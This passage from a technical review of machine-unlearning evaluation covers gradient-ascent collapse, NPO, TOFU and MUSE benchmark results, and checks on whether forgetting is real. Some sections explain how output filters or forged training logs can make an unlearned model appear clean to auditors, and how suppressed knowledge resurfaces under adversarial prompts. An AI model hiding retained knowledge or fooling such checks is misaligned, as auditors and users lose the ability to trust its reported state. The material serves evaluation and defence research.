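Gradient ascent did little damage in that experiment, but it has ruined many language models. Ordinary training lowers the loss, −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. Gradient ascent changes the parameters to raise this loss on the forget set. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, trace the resulting "catastrophic collapse" to the way this loss behaves. Together with the fact that a network uses the same parameters for many answers, their account runs as follows:

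1. The loss has no upper bound. It is 0.7 when p is one half, 4.6 when p is 0.01 and 13.8 when p is one in a million. The unlearner can always raise it further, even after passing the loss that a retrained model would have.
2. The updates don't fade. In a simple classifier, each update to the weights for the correct class is proportional to 1 − p. Ordinary training pushes p towards 1, so the updates shrink as the model improves. Gradient ascent pushes p towards 0, so the updates grow to full size and stay there.
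3. The parameters therefore keep moving away from their starting point at a roughly constant speed. They may pass close to the retrained reference on the way.
4. The same parameters also produce the answers that the model should keep. If a step that raises the loss on the forget set also raises it on the retain set, repeating the step ruins both.

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Can It Be?*, report an extreme case in which unlearning damaged retained answers almost as much as forgotten ones. They trained Llama-2-7B-chat on a version of TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about invented authors, and then unlearned 400 of the 4,000 pairs. Before unlearning, the average loss per token (a word or part of a word) was about 0.3 on both the forget set and the retain set. Gradient ascent raised it by 105.6 on the forget set and by 105.4 on the retain set. A model that gave equal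 probability to all 32,000 tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary would have a loss of only 10.4. The unlearned model was therefore much worse than uniform guessing, giving correct tokens a typical probability of about 10⁻⁴⁶.

Gradient ascent had plenty of time to damage the model in this experiment, since it went through each forgotten example about 54 times, according to the paper. A short run can be harmless. In *Unlearn and Burn*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) made one pass over 100 random CIFAR-10 images, with settings chosen to make accuracy on them about the same as on test images. The network then correctly classified 86.7 percent of the forgotten images, 88.3 percent of the test images and 99.4 percent of the retained images.

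However, stopping in time is difficult. When Zhang and colleagues used gradient ascent to make a model forget two of TOFU's 200 authors, the forgetting score peaked at the sixth update and then fell sharply. The best stopping point varied from case to case with no clear pattern.

### Gradient ascent on TOFU and MUSE

Maini and colleagues tested gradient ascent and three related methods on Llama-2-7B and the smaller Phi-1.5, with five passes over the forget set. When the models had to forget two authors, utility looked stable but forgetting failed. The p-value never exceeded 0.01 for Llama or 0.001 for Phi, below the 0.05 needed to pass. When the models had to forget 10 or 20 authors, all four methods severely reduced utility. Some of the unusable models with high forgetting scores mentioned earlier were trained by gradient ascent.

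Some models began to produce gibberish after only two passes. One answered a question about an author's future plans with "running running running". The method used on that model penalises changes to its predictions on the retain set, but the penalty did not prevent the damage.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the tests on Llama-2-7B-chat with five random seeds and found that gradient ascent failed at forgetting too. With 10 or 20 authors to forget, its average p-value peaked below 0.05 and then fell to nearly zero. A retrained model still writes fluent guesses about authors it has never seen, so a model that loses its language ability becomes less like the retrained one.

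Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, tested eight methods, including gradient ascent, on real text instead of invented biographies. The 7-billion-parameter models had to forget BBC news articles or the Harry Potter books. Most methods reduced the models' memory of the text and the facts in it, but also reduced utility. The two methods that removed memorised material especially well, negative preference optimization and task vectors, both caused a sharp drop in utility. (The task vector method trains a model further on the forget set, then moves its parameters in the opposite direction.) Both also handled larger forget sets and repeated requests poorly, and Lee and colleagues concluded that the available methods were not ready for practical use.

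Lee and colleagues also cite conflicting earlier evidence on gradient ascent. One team used it to unlearn examples from a collection of Enron emails with minimal damage to the model, while another badly harmed a model's general ability by unlearning a set of highly toxic comments.

### How later objectives limit the damage

The simplest remedy is to keep training on the retain set at the same time. Gradient difference, the GradDiff of the previous section, does this by minimising

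retain loss − forget loss

A damaged model can still score well under the formula. In the 2026 experiment by Chen, Niu and colleagues, gradient difference raised the forget loss by 11.3 and the retain loss by 1.5. The objective, which training minimises, therefore fell by 9.8, but the TOFU utility score dropped from 0.779 to 0.188. The forget loss has no upper bound, so a further increase can always outweigh the damage to retained answers.

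Negative preference optimization (NPO) replaces the forget term with one that has a limit:

NPO loss = (2/β) × log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

Here p is the probability the current model gives the forgotten answer, p₀ is the probability the original model gave it, and β is a setting, often 0.1. With that value, the loss starts at 13.9 and cannot fall below zero. Once p is one ten-billionth of p₀, the loss can fall by at most another 1.9. A 50-token answer reaches that point when the average probability of each token falls by just 37 percent.

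The updates also fade as forgetting proceeds. Each is a gradient ascent update multiplied by a weight:

weight = 2(p/p₀)^β / (1 + (p/p₀)^β)

With β = 0.1, the weight is 1 at the start, 0.18 when p/p₀ is 10⁻¹⁰ and 0.02 when it is 10⁻²⁰. Zhang and colleagues prove that this slows the model's movement away from the original for a simple classifier with at least as many parameters as forgotten examples, provided the examples barely overlap. The distance from the original model grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but with the logarithm of that number under NPO. Between step 100 and step 10,000, it grows a hundredfold under gradient ascent and roughly doubles under NPO.

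On TOFU, only variants of NPO passed the test for forgetting 10 authors. For 20 authors, only NPO with a retain term passed while keeping most of the model's utility. With more weight on the retain term, it passed even after forgetting 90 percent of the authors, with a utility score above 0.55.

A retain term with a moderate weight improved both the forgetting score and utility. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the term preserves the form of the answers while NPO removes the facts. The model would then write fluent but wrong answers, as the retrained reference does. When they increased the weight from 2 to 5, forgetting got worse again.

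NPO reduced the damage but did not eliminate it. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) found that NPO lost an average of 17 percent of utility across the three standard TOFU tasks. The paper measured each method at the point where its forgetting score was highest, which may not be where utility was best. Its own method trains a helper model to remember the forget set and forget the retain set, then subtracts the helper's output from the main model's. This method lost almost no utility. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) also kept most of the utility, by replacing gradient ascent with a bounded loss. Some of its runs still went too far, and their forgetting scores reached the best possible value and then got worse.

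### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer methods do much better than those early baselines. *UCD* (2025) leaves the main model unchanged and corrects its output with two smaller models. On the news task from MUSE, it came close to the retrained reference on forgetting and utility together. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) reports the best forgetting score on TOFU at the time, with utility preserved even when the model had to forget 20 authors. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) reports higher forgetting scores than competing methods on tasks with two and ten authors. It also reports far less word overlap between the model's answers and the forgotten ones, though less overlap is not always better.

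*Stable Forgetting* (2025) addresses the cause of collapse inside the network. It shows that gradient ascent can make the weights and gradients in parts of a language model grow uncontrollably, even with a retain term. To prevent this, it passes the trainable weights through a sine function, which keeps them within fixed limits. The paper reports improvements of up to eleven orders of magnitude in the trade-off between forgetting and utility. If this figure comes from TOFU's p-value, the improvement is less dramatic than it sounds, because with 400 questions the p-value rises by a factor of 10¹¹ when the largest gap between the two distributions shrinks from 0.27 to 0.10.

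Collapse still occurs in recent comparisons. The table shows results from the Llama-2-7B-chat experiment by Chen, Niu and colleagues. Accuracy is the share of tokens that the model predicts correctly, and a score of 0.5 on the membership test is no better than guessing.

| Method | Forget accuracy | Retain accuracy | TOFU utility | Membership test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 90.7% | 92.4% | 0.779 | 0.999 |
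| More training on the retain set | 94.1% | 99.7% | 0.966 | 1.000 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.000 | 0.447 |
| GRU | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.000 | 0.457 |
| Gradient difference | 48.5% | 76.9% | 0.188 | 0.186 |
| SCRUB | 56.2% | 87.8% | 0.575 | 0.216 |
| HAMU-Q | 75.4% | 97.6% | 0.907 | 0.552 |

HAMU-Q is the paper's own method. SCRUB pushes the model's predictions away from the original model's on the forget set and keeps them close on the retain set. Gradient ascent and GRU both produce collapsed models that don't work, but only the retain accuracy and the utility score show this. Both methods score very well on the two forgetting measures: they have the lowest forget accuracy, GRU is the closest to 0.5 on the membership test, and gradient ascent is almost exactly as close as HAMU-Q.

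GRU's result is surprising because GRU is meant to remove the part of each update that harms retained data. The paper describes a version of GRU that makes this correction when the gradients of the forget and retain losses point in opposing directions, which is when raising the forget loss does not harm retained data. If the code follows this description, it leaves the harmful updates unchanged, which would explain why GRU's scores are almost the same as gradient ascent's.

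Settings also affect the results. In the table, where all methods used the same learning rate, gradient difference kept only 24 percent of its TOFU utility. It scored 0.79 for utility in the OpenUnlearning comparison, where Dorna and colleagues tuned each method separately. The two measures differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a poor result may reflect the settings as much as the method.

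Some of HAMU-Q's gain in utility probably comes from the extra training it provides. Further training on the retain set alone raised utility from 0.779 to 0.966, so the original model had not finished learning. The table has no retrained reference, so the reader cannot tell how a model trained to the same standard on the retain set would score.

### When a small step must cost utility

The same June 2026 paper asks when forgetting must reduce utility. Let g_f be the gradient of the forget loss, the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises that loss fastest, and let g_r be the same for the retain loss. The measure of hardness is their dot product:

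κ = g_r · g_f = ‖g_r‖ ‖g_f‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between them. When κ is large and positive, a step that raises the forget loss tends to raise the retain loss as well.

Suppose the unlearner may move the parameters by a distance of at most R and must raise the forget loss by at least Q. When the two gradients are less than 90 degrees apart, the threshold follows from geometry:

1. To leave the retain loss unchanged, the step must be perpendicular to g_r.
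2. The best such step follows the part of g_f that is perpendicular to g_r. This part has length ‖g_f‖ sin θ.
3. A full step in that direction raises the forget loss by R‖g_f‖ sin θ, and no permitted step achieves more without raising the retain loss.
4. If Q is larger than this, every step that forgets enough also raises the retain loss.

In terms of κ, the damage is unavoidable when

κ > κ₂ = √(‖g_r‖² ‖g_f‖² − Q² ‖g_r‖² / R²)

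If the gradients have length 1 and Q is half of R, in line with the paper's usual settings, the threshold κ₂ is 0.87, which corresponds to an angle of 30 degrees.

| Angle between gradients | κ | Lowest possible change in retain loss, divided by R |
|---|---|---|
| 120° | −0.5 | −1.00 |
| 90° | 0 | −0.87 |
| 60° | 0.5 | −0.50 |
| 30° | 0.87 | 0 |
| 10° | 0.98 | +0.34 |
| 0° | 1 | +0.50 |

When the angle between the retain and forget gradients is 120 degrees or more, ordinary training on the retain set already raises the forget loss enough. Between 120 and 30 degrees, the unlearner has to combine the two gradients but can still improve both losses. HAMU takes the best permitted step at each update and can stop once κ passes the threshold.

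Chen, Niu and colleagues tested the measure on a small network, ResNet-20, trained on CIFAR-10. They started with one whole class as the forget set and replaced 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of it with images from the rest of the training data. Estimated hardness rose almost in line with this percentage, with correlations of 0.994 and 0.986 for two versions of HAMU. At 0 percent, HAMU and gradient difference both raised the forget loss and lowered the retain loss. At 75 percent, only HAMU made appreciable progress on either loss without harming the other. At 100 percent, no method could separate the two losses.

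The language model experiment gave a similar result. Hardness averaged 0.00040 in the ordinary setting and 0.00061 when the retain set also contained paraphrases of all 400 forgotten answers. Hardness also increased during unlearning, as fewer directions could still improve both losses.

HAMU itself can reduce a model's utility when it forgets. In a test of forgetting a whole class with batches of 128 images, accuracy on the forget set was 0 percent, as it would be after retraining, but accuracy on the retain set was only 72.7 percent. With batches of 512, accuracy was 18.1 percent on the forget set and 88.8 percent on the retain set.

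The threshold applies to small steps from the current parameters, for a chosen Q. It doesn't show that every good unlearned model must lose utility, since a retrained model may be too far away to reach by small steps without passing through worse models. The calculation also treats any rise in the forget loss as an improvement. For a random sample of images, as in the earlier CIFAR-10 example, the right amount of forgetting is small. A language model retrained on paraphrases of the forgotten answers would still know the facts. Some of the "unavoidable" loss of utility in these harder cases may therefore come from requiring more forgetting than retraining would produce.

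### Separating avoidable damage from the cost of losing data

Determining how much of a loss was avoidable requires comparison with a retrained model, and only some of the studies have one. Zhang and colleagues ran a clear test on artificial data, with 200 examples to forget and 1,000 to retain. They measured how far each model's predictions were from those of a retrained model on both sets. Within 1,200 steps, all but one of the methods came very close to the retrained model on the forget set. But with gradient ascent, the distance on the retain set kept growing, even with a retain term. Since this distance is zero for the retrained model, the growth is avoidable damage.

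| Study | Comparison for utility | Can it identify avoidable damage? |
|---|---|---|
| *Boundary Unlearning* | Retrained network | Yes. All of the loss from Fisher forgetting was avoidable |
| Maini and colleagues | Model trained on the retained authors only | Yes. They treat its utility as an upper limit for unlearning |
| Zhang and colleagues, artificial data | Retrained classifier | Yes, on the retain set |
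| *UCD*, news articles | Retrained model | Yes |
| Chen, Niu and colleagues, language model | Model before unlearning | No |

*UCD* had no such reference for MUSE's Harry Potter task and left it out, because a version of Llama 2 not trained on the books would have required pretraining from scratch. Evaluators without a reference can still report the total loss, but they should not attribute all of it to the unlearning method.

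Even without a reference, we can sometimes tell that the damage was avoidable. The gradient ascent model in the 2026 table predicts 0.2 percent of retained tokens correctly. Retraining a model on 3,600 of the 4,000 answers would not destroy its ability to predict those 3,600.

### Exact unlearning and manipulated requests

An exact unlearner matches retraining only if the request names data that were in the training set. Huang and colleagues prove that a false request can produce a model that misclassifies the entire retain set. Their learner builds a linear classifier by adding up contributions from the training examples, and their unlearner subtracts the contributions of the examples in the request. With high probability, the trained classifier gets every training example right, and for valid requests the unlearner matches retraining exactly. Some slightly altered versions of the forget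 set cause the failure because the unlearner subtracts whatever the request contains, including contributions that the learner never added.

This does not contradict the definition of exact unlearning, which covers only forget sets drawn from the training data. The proof concerns a linear classifier with far more dimensions than examples, so it doesn't carry over directly to neural networks. Huang and colleagues tested gradient ascent on neural networks and found that manipulated requests reduced test accuracy to as low as 3.6 percent on CIFAR-10 and 0.4 percent on ImageNet, a larger set of photographs. Unmanipulated requests of up to 100 images left average CIFAR-10 test accuracy between 87 and 88 percent, so the manipulation caused almost all of the loss.

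A developer who keeps the training data can match each request to stored examples and unlearn only the stored copies. This keeps altered data out of the unlearner, but the choice of genuine examples can still affect how much the model is damaged. Huang and colleagues drew 3,000 random sets of ten real CIFAR-10 training images and applied gradient ascent to each. A typical set led to an error rate of 3.8 percent on the retain set, while the worst led to 30.9 percent. When they retrained the model instead, the choice of images had a slightly larger effect as the forget set grew, because retraining then leaves out more data. Leaving out ten of 50,000 images can hardly account for an extra 27 points of error, so nearly all of the damage in the worst case was avoidable. An evaluation should therefore test many forget sets of the same size and report the worst result alongside the average.

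## Checking a good joint score for missing forgetting and hidden damage

A collapsed model does badly on any well-designed joint score. But a model that has forgotten nothing can do well if something hides its knowledge from the test, as can a model whose damaged abilities nobody tests. Evaluators therefore need further checks before they trust a good score.

### Check what the unlearner changed

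The opposite trivial solution is to return the original model unchanged, which keeps its performance but forgets nothing. Evaluators can often catch this by scoring the original model, but it sometimes scores high. With a random forget set, the unchanged CIFAR-10 network in the earlier example had a tug-of-war (ToW) score of 0.95, where 1 means the same accuracy as the retrained reference.

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that an owner could even pass off an untouched model as an unlearned one. Most neural networks learn in small steps, each calculated from a small group of training examples, or minibatch. Suppose a model learns from the data 2, 4, 6 and 8, using squared error and two examples per step, and always pairs the 8 with the 2. Each step depends only on the average of its two examples. The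 pair 4 and 6 has the same average as 2 and 8, so it produces the same step. If someone asks the owner to delete the 8, the owner can keep the model, replace "2 and 8" with "4 and 6" throughout the training log, and offer the log as proof that the model never used the 8.

Thudi and colleagues call this forging. For neural networks they look for near matches, which are easier to find with large minibatches:

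1. Each step uses the average gradient of b examples. If the gradients of single examples have total variance σ², the average has variance σ²/b.
2. By Markov's inequality, the average is at least a distance r from its expected value with probability at most σ²/(br²).
3. Two minibatches whose averages both fall within r of that value differ by at most 2r, so one can stand in for the other.

They tested the idea on LeNet5, a small network that classifies the handwritten digits in MNIST. For each training step that used the image to be forgotten, they drew random minibatches without that image and kept the one that gave the most similar step. With 1,000 images per minibatch, the forged step ended about 0.000001 from the original in parameter space. This distance stayed below 0.0001 even when they drew replacements from only 1,000 of the 60,000 training images.

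Thudi and colleagues conclude that neither a model nor its training log can prove that the owner removed an example, so an auditor has to check the unlearning procedure itself. They suggest verifiable computation, which lets an auditor confirm which data a computation used. An owner could still run the computation on forged minibatches, so the auditor would also need some control over where the data came from.

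The argument refutes a weaker definition than exact unlearning. It shows that some way of training without the 8 could have produced the same model. Exact unlearning fixes the learner in advance, and a learner that computes the mean returns 4 on 2, 4 and 6, so a model left at 5 has not exactly unlearned the 8. Thudi and colleagues extend the argument to distributions by changing how often the learner draws each minibatch, but that means choosing a new learner after the request. Their practical conclusion still holds, because exact unlearning is a property of a procedure, and nobody can confirm it by inspecting one model.

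Forged logs may be easier to spot than the MNIST experiment suggests. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) finds that a verifier can easily detect existing forgeries because their gradients differ too much from the originals. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) cites evidence that tiny rounding errors grow during training and make precise replication infeasible. *zkUnlearner* (2025) develops a way to audit the procedure with zero-knowledge proofs, which can confirm a computation without revealing the data.

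Most evaluators have no training log and must rely on the model's outputs, which a developer can easily control. Suppose a developer takes the original CIFAR-10 network and adds a filter that replaces the answer "aeroplane" with the network's second choice. Accuracy on the aeroplane images to be forgotten falls from 99 percent to 0, while accuracy on the other nine classes stays at about 99 percent on training images and 94 percent on test images. The retrained reference has the same accuracies, so the filtered network's ToW score is about 1.

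A filter can do the same for a language model. In the earlier example with two multiple-choice tests, a filter that recognises hazardous questions and answers them at random would lower the hazardous score to 25 percent and leave the general score at 65 percent. Forgetting, rescaled utility and their harmonic mean would all be 1. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2026) presents two working systems of this kind, which pass output checks for requests to forget a class or particular examples without any internal unlearning.

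Some serious methods, such as UCD, also correct only the output. This may be enough for a company that keeps the model on its own servers. But if the company publishes the parameters, anyone can run the main model without the correction.

### Check the model's internal representations

An evaluator with access to the parameters can look for knowledge that the outputs no longer show. An image classifier turns a picture into a list of numbers, called features, and its last layer turns them into a label. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) froze the features of unlearned networks and trained a new last layer, called a linear probe, on all the classes. If the features still separate the forgotten class from the others, the probe can recognise it.

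The table shows some of their results for a ResNet-18 network that had to forget one CIFAR-10 class. The random-label method trains the network on the forgotten images with random labels. NegGrad+ is a form of gradient difference.

| Network | Retained classes, output | Forgotten class, output | Forgotten class, probe | Probe compared with reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.98% | 93.98% | 94.02% | +16.7 points |
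| Retrained reference | 94.74% | 0% | 77.35% | 0 |
| Random-label | 92.93% | 0% | 92.49% | +15.1 points |
| SCRUB | 91.37% | 0% | 74.79% | −2.6 points |
| NegGrad+ | 92.85% | 0% | 67.09% | −10.3 points |

The three unlearning methods look almost equally good from their outputs. The probe separates them, but only if the evaluator compares each result with that of a retrained network. The retrained network never saw the forgotten class, yet its probe recognised 77 percent of the images, because features learned from nine classes also help to distinguish a tenth. By that standard, the random-label network kept almost all its information about the class, SCRUB came close to the retrained network, and NegGrad+ removed too much.

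Changing only the last layer was enough to hide the class. When the random-label method was applied with every other layer frozen, accuracy was 0 percent on the forgotten class and 93.39 percent on the others. Both figures are close to the reference's, and combining the differences as in ToW gives a score of 0.99. The features are exactly the original network's, so a probe would again recognise about 94 percent of the forgotten images. Gao and colleagues explain that the last layer's weights for a class normally point towards the average of that class's features. Unlearning turned the forgotten class's weights away from that average but left its features grouped together.

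Results on CIFAR-100 show why the reference matters. After one of the 100 classes was removed, the retrained network's probe scored 85.2 percent on that class, higher than the original network's 75.0 percent and every unlearning method's score. The probe therefore gives no sign that any method kept too much information about the class.

Gao and colleagues treat a lower probe score as better. They propose a family of methods that ties each class's last-layer weights to its average features, and one version lowered the CIFAR-10 probe score to 31 percent. That may suit a developer who wants to remove an ability, but it is 46 points below the retrained model's score, which is the target when the goal is to imitate retraining. They also state that these methods consistently score below the retrained reference, but two of the five versions scored above it on CIFAR-10, at about 85 percent.

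### Check forgetting outside the benchmark's questions

A model can fail a benchmark's exact questions and still answer them in other forms. Lizzo and Heck tested this by translating TOFU's questions about invented authors into other languages. They used UNLEARN, which finds the part of the model's weights that holds the target facts and subtracts it. The table shows results for Llama 3 with 400 forgotten questions, where a p-value above 0.1 counts as a pass. Column D, calculated from the p-value, is the gap between the model and the reference in TOFU's forgetting test.

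| Unlearned in | Tested in | p-value | D | Utility before | Utility after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 0.257 | 0.07 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| English | Hindi | 0.040 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Hindi | Hindi | 0.154 | 0.08 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| Hindi | English | 0.002 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| Hindi | Italian | 0.0000009 | 0.19 | 0.61 | 0.40 |

After unlearning in English, the model also passed in Spanish, Italian and Hindi written in the Latin alphabet. It narrowly failed in ordinary Hindi script, since a D of about 0.09 would have passed. Unlearning in Hindi transferred much less well.

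These failures don't prove that the model still knew the facts, since a model that doesn't know them can also fail TOFU's test. The three failures in the table came with large losses of utility, so they may reflect damage to the model instead. To tell the two explanations apart, an evaluator could check how often the model answers correctly in the language where it failed. The study covers only one unlearning method and only facts learned in fine-tuning.

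Lizzo and Heck propose that benchmarks test forgetting at three levels, first with the original questions, then with the same questions as paraphrases, translations, other scripts or images, and finally with a determined attacker trying to recover the information. In *SoK*, a survey of research on unlearning in language models, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) review evidence that many methods fail at the last level. Forgotten answers can return under adversarial prompts or after further training on harmless data.

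Recovery tests need a control. Ren and colleagues cite a finding that one type of attack is strong enough to make a model produce text it never learned. Evaluators can run the same attack on a reference model retrained without the data to be forgotten to see how much of the apparent recovery comes from the attack itself.

### Check abilities that the utility tests leave out

Damage near the forgotten topic can be too narrow to affect a general test. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) studied a 7-billion-parameter model after unlearning with RMU, which disrupts a model's internal activations on hazardous text. Accuracy on MMLU fell only from 58.5 to 57.4 percent, so the model kept 97 percent of its above-chance score.

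They then asked it 105 harmless questions built from keywords in the hazardous biology texts, after removing any question that those texts could answer. Another language model rated the answers from 1 to 10. The average rating fell from 7.8 before unlearning to 4.5 afterwards. After unlearning, 45.7 percent of the answers got a 1, which usually means an incomplete or meaningless response, while none of the original model's answers had. The unlearned model could not coherently explain how virology relates to other sciences.

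The paper's abstract also reports a figure of 98.7 percent, from 75 questions that a search program selected because the unlearned model failed on them. The figure shows that such failures exist, but not how common they are. The study has no reference model retrained without the hazardous texts, though such a model would presumably still write coherent sentences about virology.

After unlearning with another method, Ko and colleagues tried to repair the damage by training the model on the harmless questions it had failed. None of its answers to the neighbouring questions then got the lowest rating, but the model again gave harmful answers to 10 or 90 percent of the forgotten prompts, depending on the training objective. A new search also found new failures.

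A utility test that uses only multiple-choice questions can also miss damage. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) finds that NPO and similar methods keep about as much multiple-choice accuracy as methods that alter a model's internal representations, but do substantially worse when the model has to write its own answers.

*RA²* (2026) recommends testing harmless requests that mention a person, source or subject close to the forgotten one, because models with similar general utility can differ sharply on them. Users also mix topics in one prompt. Ren and colleagues describe a related test that puts a question about forgotten material next to one about retained material, and report that unlearned models often fail to answer the retained question too. They suggest that these models have learned to detect the forgotten material and respond as if they lacked the knowledge.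 The test can therefore reveal both damage to utility and knowledge that the model has suppressed but not lost.

Ren and colleagues make two criticisms of standard utility tests. The first is that each unlearning benchmark defines utility in its own way. Developers already run internal tests before releasing a model, and a model that does well on TOFU's questions may still fail them. Ren and colleagues argue that unlearning is acceptable only if performance on the developer's own tests remains stable.

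Their second criticism is that utility tends to fall less when sentences in the retain set used during unlearning resemble those in the forget set. Gradient ascent makes the model worse at predicting all the words in a forgotten example, including ordinary ones such as "Who is the author of" in "Who is the author of *Watermelon on the Moon*?" Training on retain-set questions with the same wording repairs much of this harm. TOFU provides such a retain set, since all its invented authors come with similar questions. A company that cannot predict deletion requests may have no matching data, so it should expect more damage than the benchmark shows. Evaluators can measure the difference by repeating the test with a less similar retain set.

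TOFU and MUSE also teach the model new material just before unlearning it. This makes the results harder to interpret because, as Ren and colleagues point out, any further training can make a model lose what it has recently learned. A useful control is to train the original model on the retain set alone for the same number of steps. In the comparison by Chen, Niu and colleagues described earlier, the control model kept the answers that the other methods were meant to remove, so ordinary forgetting could not explain those methods' results.

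### Check that the reference is well defined

Many of these checks depend on a retrained reference, which may not exist. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, recommend using the best available substitute and stating what it approximates. If the model learned the forget set during fine-tuning, the evaluator can rerun just that stage without the forget set. The evaluator can also retrain smaller models or use a checkpoint saved before the model trained on the forget set.

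Even with enough computing power, matching the reference may be impossible for some methods. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, study models trained in several stages, as most language models are. They consider "local" unlearning methods, which use only gradients from the forget set and don't know the order of the training stages. Their theorem covers gradient ascent on linear models with many parameters:

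1. Train one model on dataset A and then on dataset B, and another on B and then on A. Each stage fits its data while staying close to the previous model, so the two models end up different.
2. Apply the same gradient ascent steps to both. Each step pushes a model's predictions on the forget set further from the correct values, by an amount proportional to its current error.
3. The difference between the two models therefore grows at every step. With a single parameter, the difference after t steps is (1 + m)^t times the original difference, where m is a positive number that depends on the step size and the forget set.
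4. Once the models are far enough apart, they cannot both be close to the same reference.

For example, if m is 0.1, a difference of 0.01 grows to about 1.2 after 50 steps. The theorem assumes that both models share one reference, but retraining on A and then B would normally give a different model from retraining on B and then A.

The language model experiments avoid this problem. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on four datasets: general instructions, TOFU's invented authors, mathematics, and refusals of unsafe requests. The first three datasets always came in the same order, while the refusals came first, second, third or last. The researchers then applied the methods to make the models unlearn the refusals. Without the refusal training, all four versions of a model would have had the same training, so they share a reference.

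The same unlearning procedure had very different effects on the four versions. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, one pass of gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability of the refusals by 14.9 when the model had learned them first, but by only 2.9 when it had learned them last. In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, unlearning was slowest when the refusals had been learned last. Training order also changed the effect of unlearning on mathematics accuracy by more than 20 percentage points in two of the larger models.

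Training order also affected whether forgetting spread to other wordings. In a smaller experiment with 40 unsafe prompts, a Llama model learned two differently worded answers to each prompt and then unlearned one of them. Both answers became less likely than a refusal in only two of the six training orders, while in the other four only the unlearned answer did.

Yu and colleagues conclude that no method can be local, ignore the training order and always match retraining all at once. The experiments show that models with the same reference diverge from each other, but they don't measure how far each model is from that reference. The result also doesn't cover methods that use the retain set, change the original training or come with a formal guarantee. For local methods, a good score on one model is weak evidence about another model trained on the same data, so evaluators should test several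 training orders.

### Match the checks to the aim

Researchers disagree about whether retraining is the right standard. Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the term "machine unlearning" for making a model approximately indistinguishable from one retrained without a precisely specified forget set. They would use other names, such as suppression, editing or alignment, for making a model refuse requests or lose knowledge of a topic. They argue that these other goals depend on policy. A developer who wants a model to forget how to make bombs, for instance, must decide whether to block only step-by-step instructions or some general chemistry as well.

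Yoon and colleagues make a similar objection to utility requirements, which depend on choices made for each application about which abilities count and how much loss is acceptable. Sometimes a model meets such a requirement because it has failed to unlearn. Suppose a company trains a model on another company's worked solutions without permission, and its score on a mathematics test rises from 40 to 60 percent. After a deletion request, an unlearned model scores 59 percent. Compared with the original model, it has kept almost all its utility. But a model retrained without the solutions would score 40 percent, so most of the benefit of the unauthorised data remains. They therefore recommend comparing utility with the reference and using new problems to test for abilities that the forget set may have produced.

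This reasoning doesn't apply to hazardous knowledge, because a model that matches the reference perfectly may have learned the same dangerous facts from other documents. *The Erasure Illusion* (2025) describes the goal here as removing everything a model could have learned or derived from the forget set. Evaluators therefore test how the model behaves and what abilities it keeps, as they do with WMDP and MMLU. Ren and colleagues add that legal deletion may require real removal, while controlling a model's output may be enough in many commercial products.

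The two sides are closer than the argument over the word suggests. Yoon and colleagues accept that suppression is useful and would tolerate qualified terms such as "data unlearning" and "behavior unlearning", provided that each comes with a stated guarantee and a matching test. Their main complaint is about papers that promise deletion and then report only that the model stopped giving certain answers. The aim determines which checks an evaluator needs:

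| Aim | Standard | Checks on forgetting | Checks on utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete particular training data | Retrained reference, or a stated substitute | Distance from the reference, membership tests, probes and recovery tests on both models, an audit of the procedure | Match the reference, including abilities it lacks |
| Remove a hazardous ability | Stated limits on what the model can do | Paraphrases, translations, written answers, probes and recovery tests | Harmless questions near the topic, mixed prompts, the developer's release tests |
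| Stop a hosted system from giving certain answers | Stated policy on answers | Paraphrases, translations and adversarial prompts | Wrongful refusals, mixed prompts, the developer's release tests |
| Undo the effect of poisoned data | Model trained without the poisoned data | Direct tests for the behaviour that the attacker planted | Match the reference on clean data |
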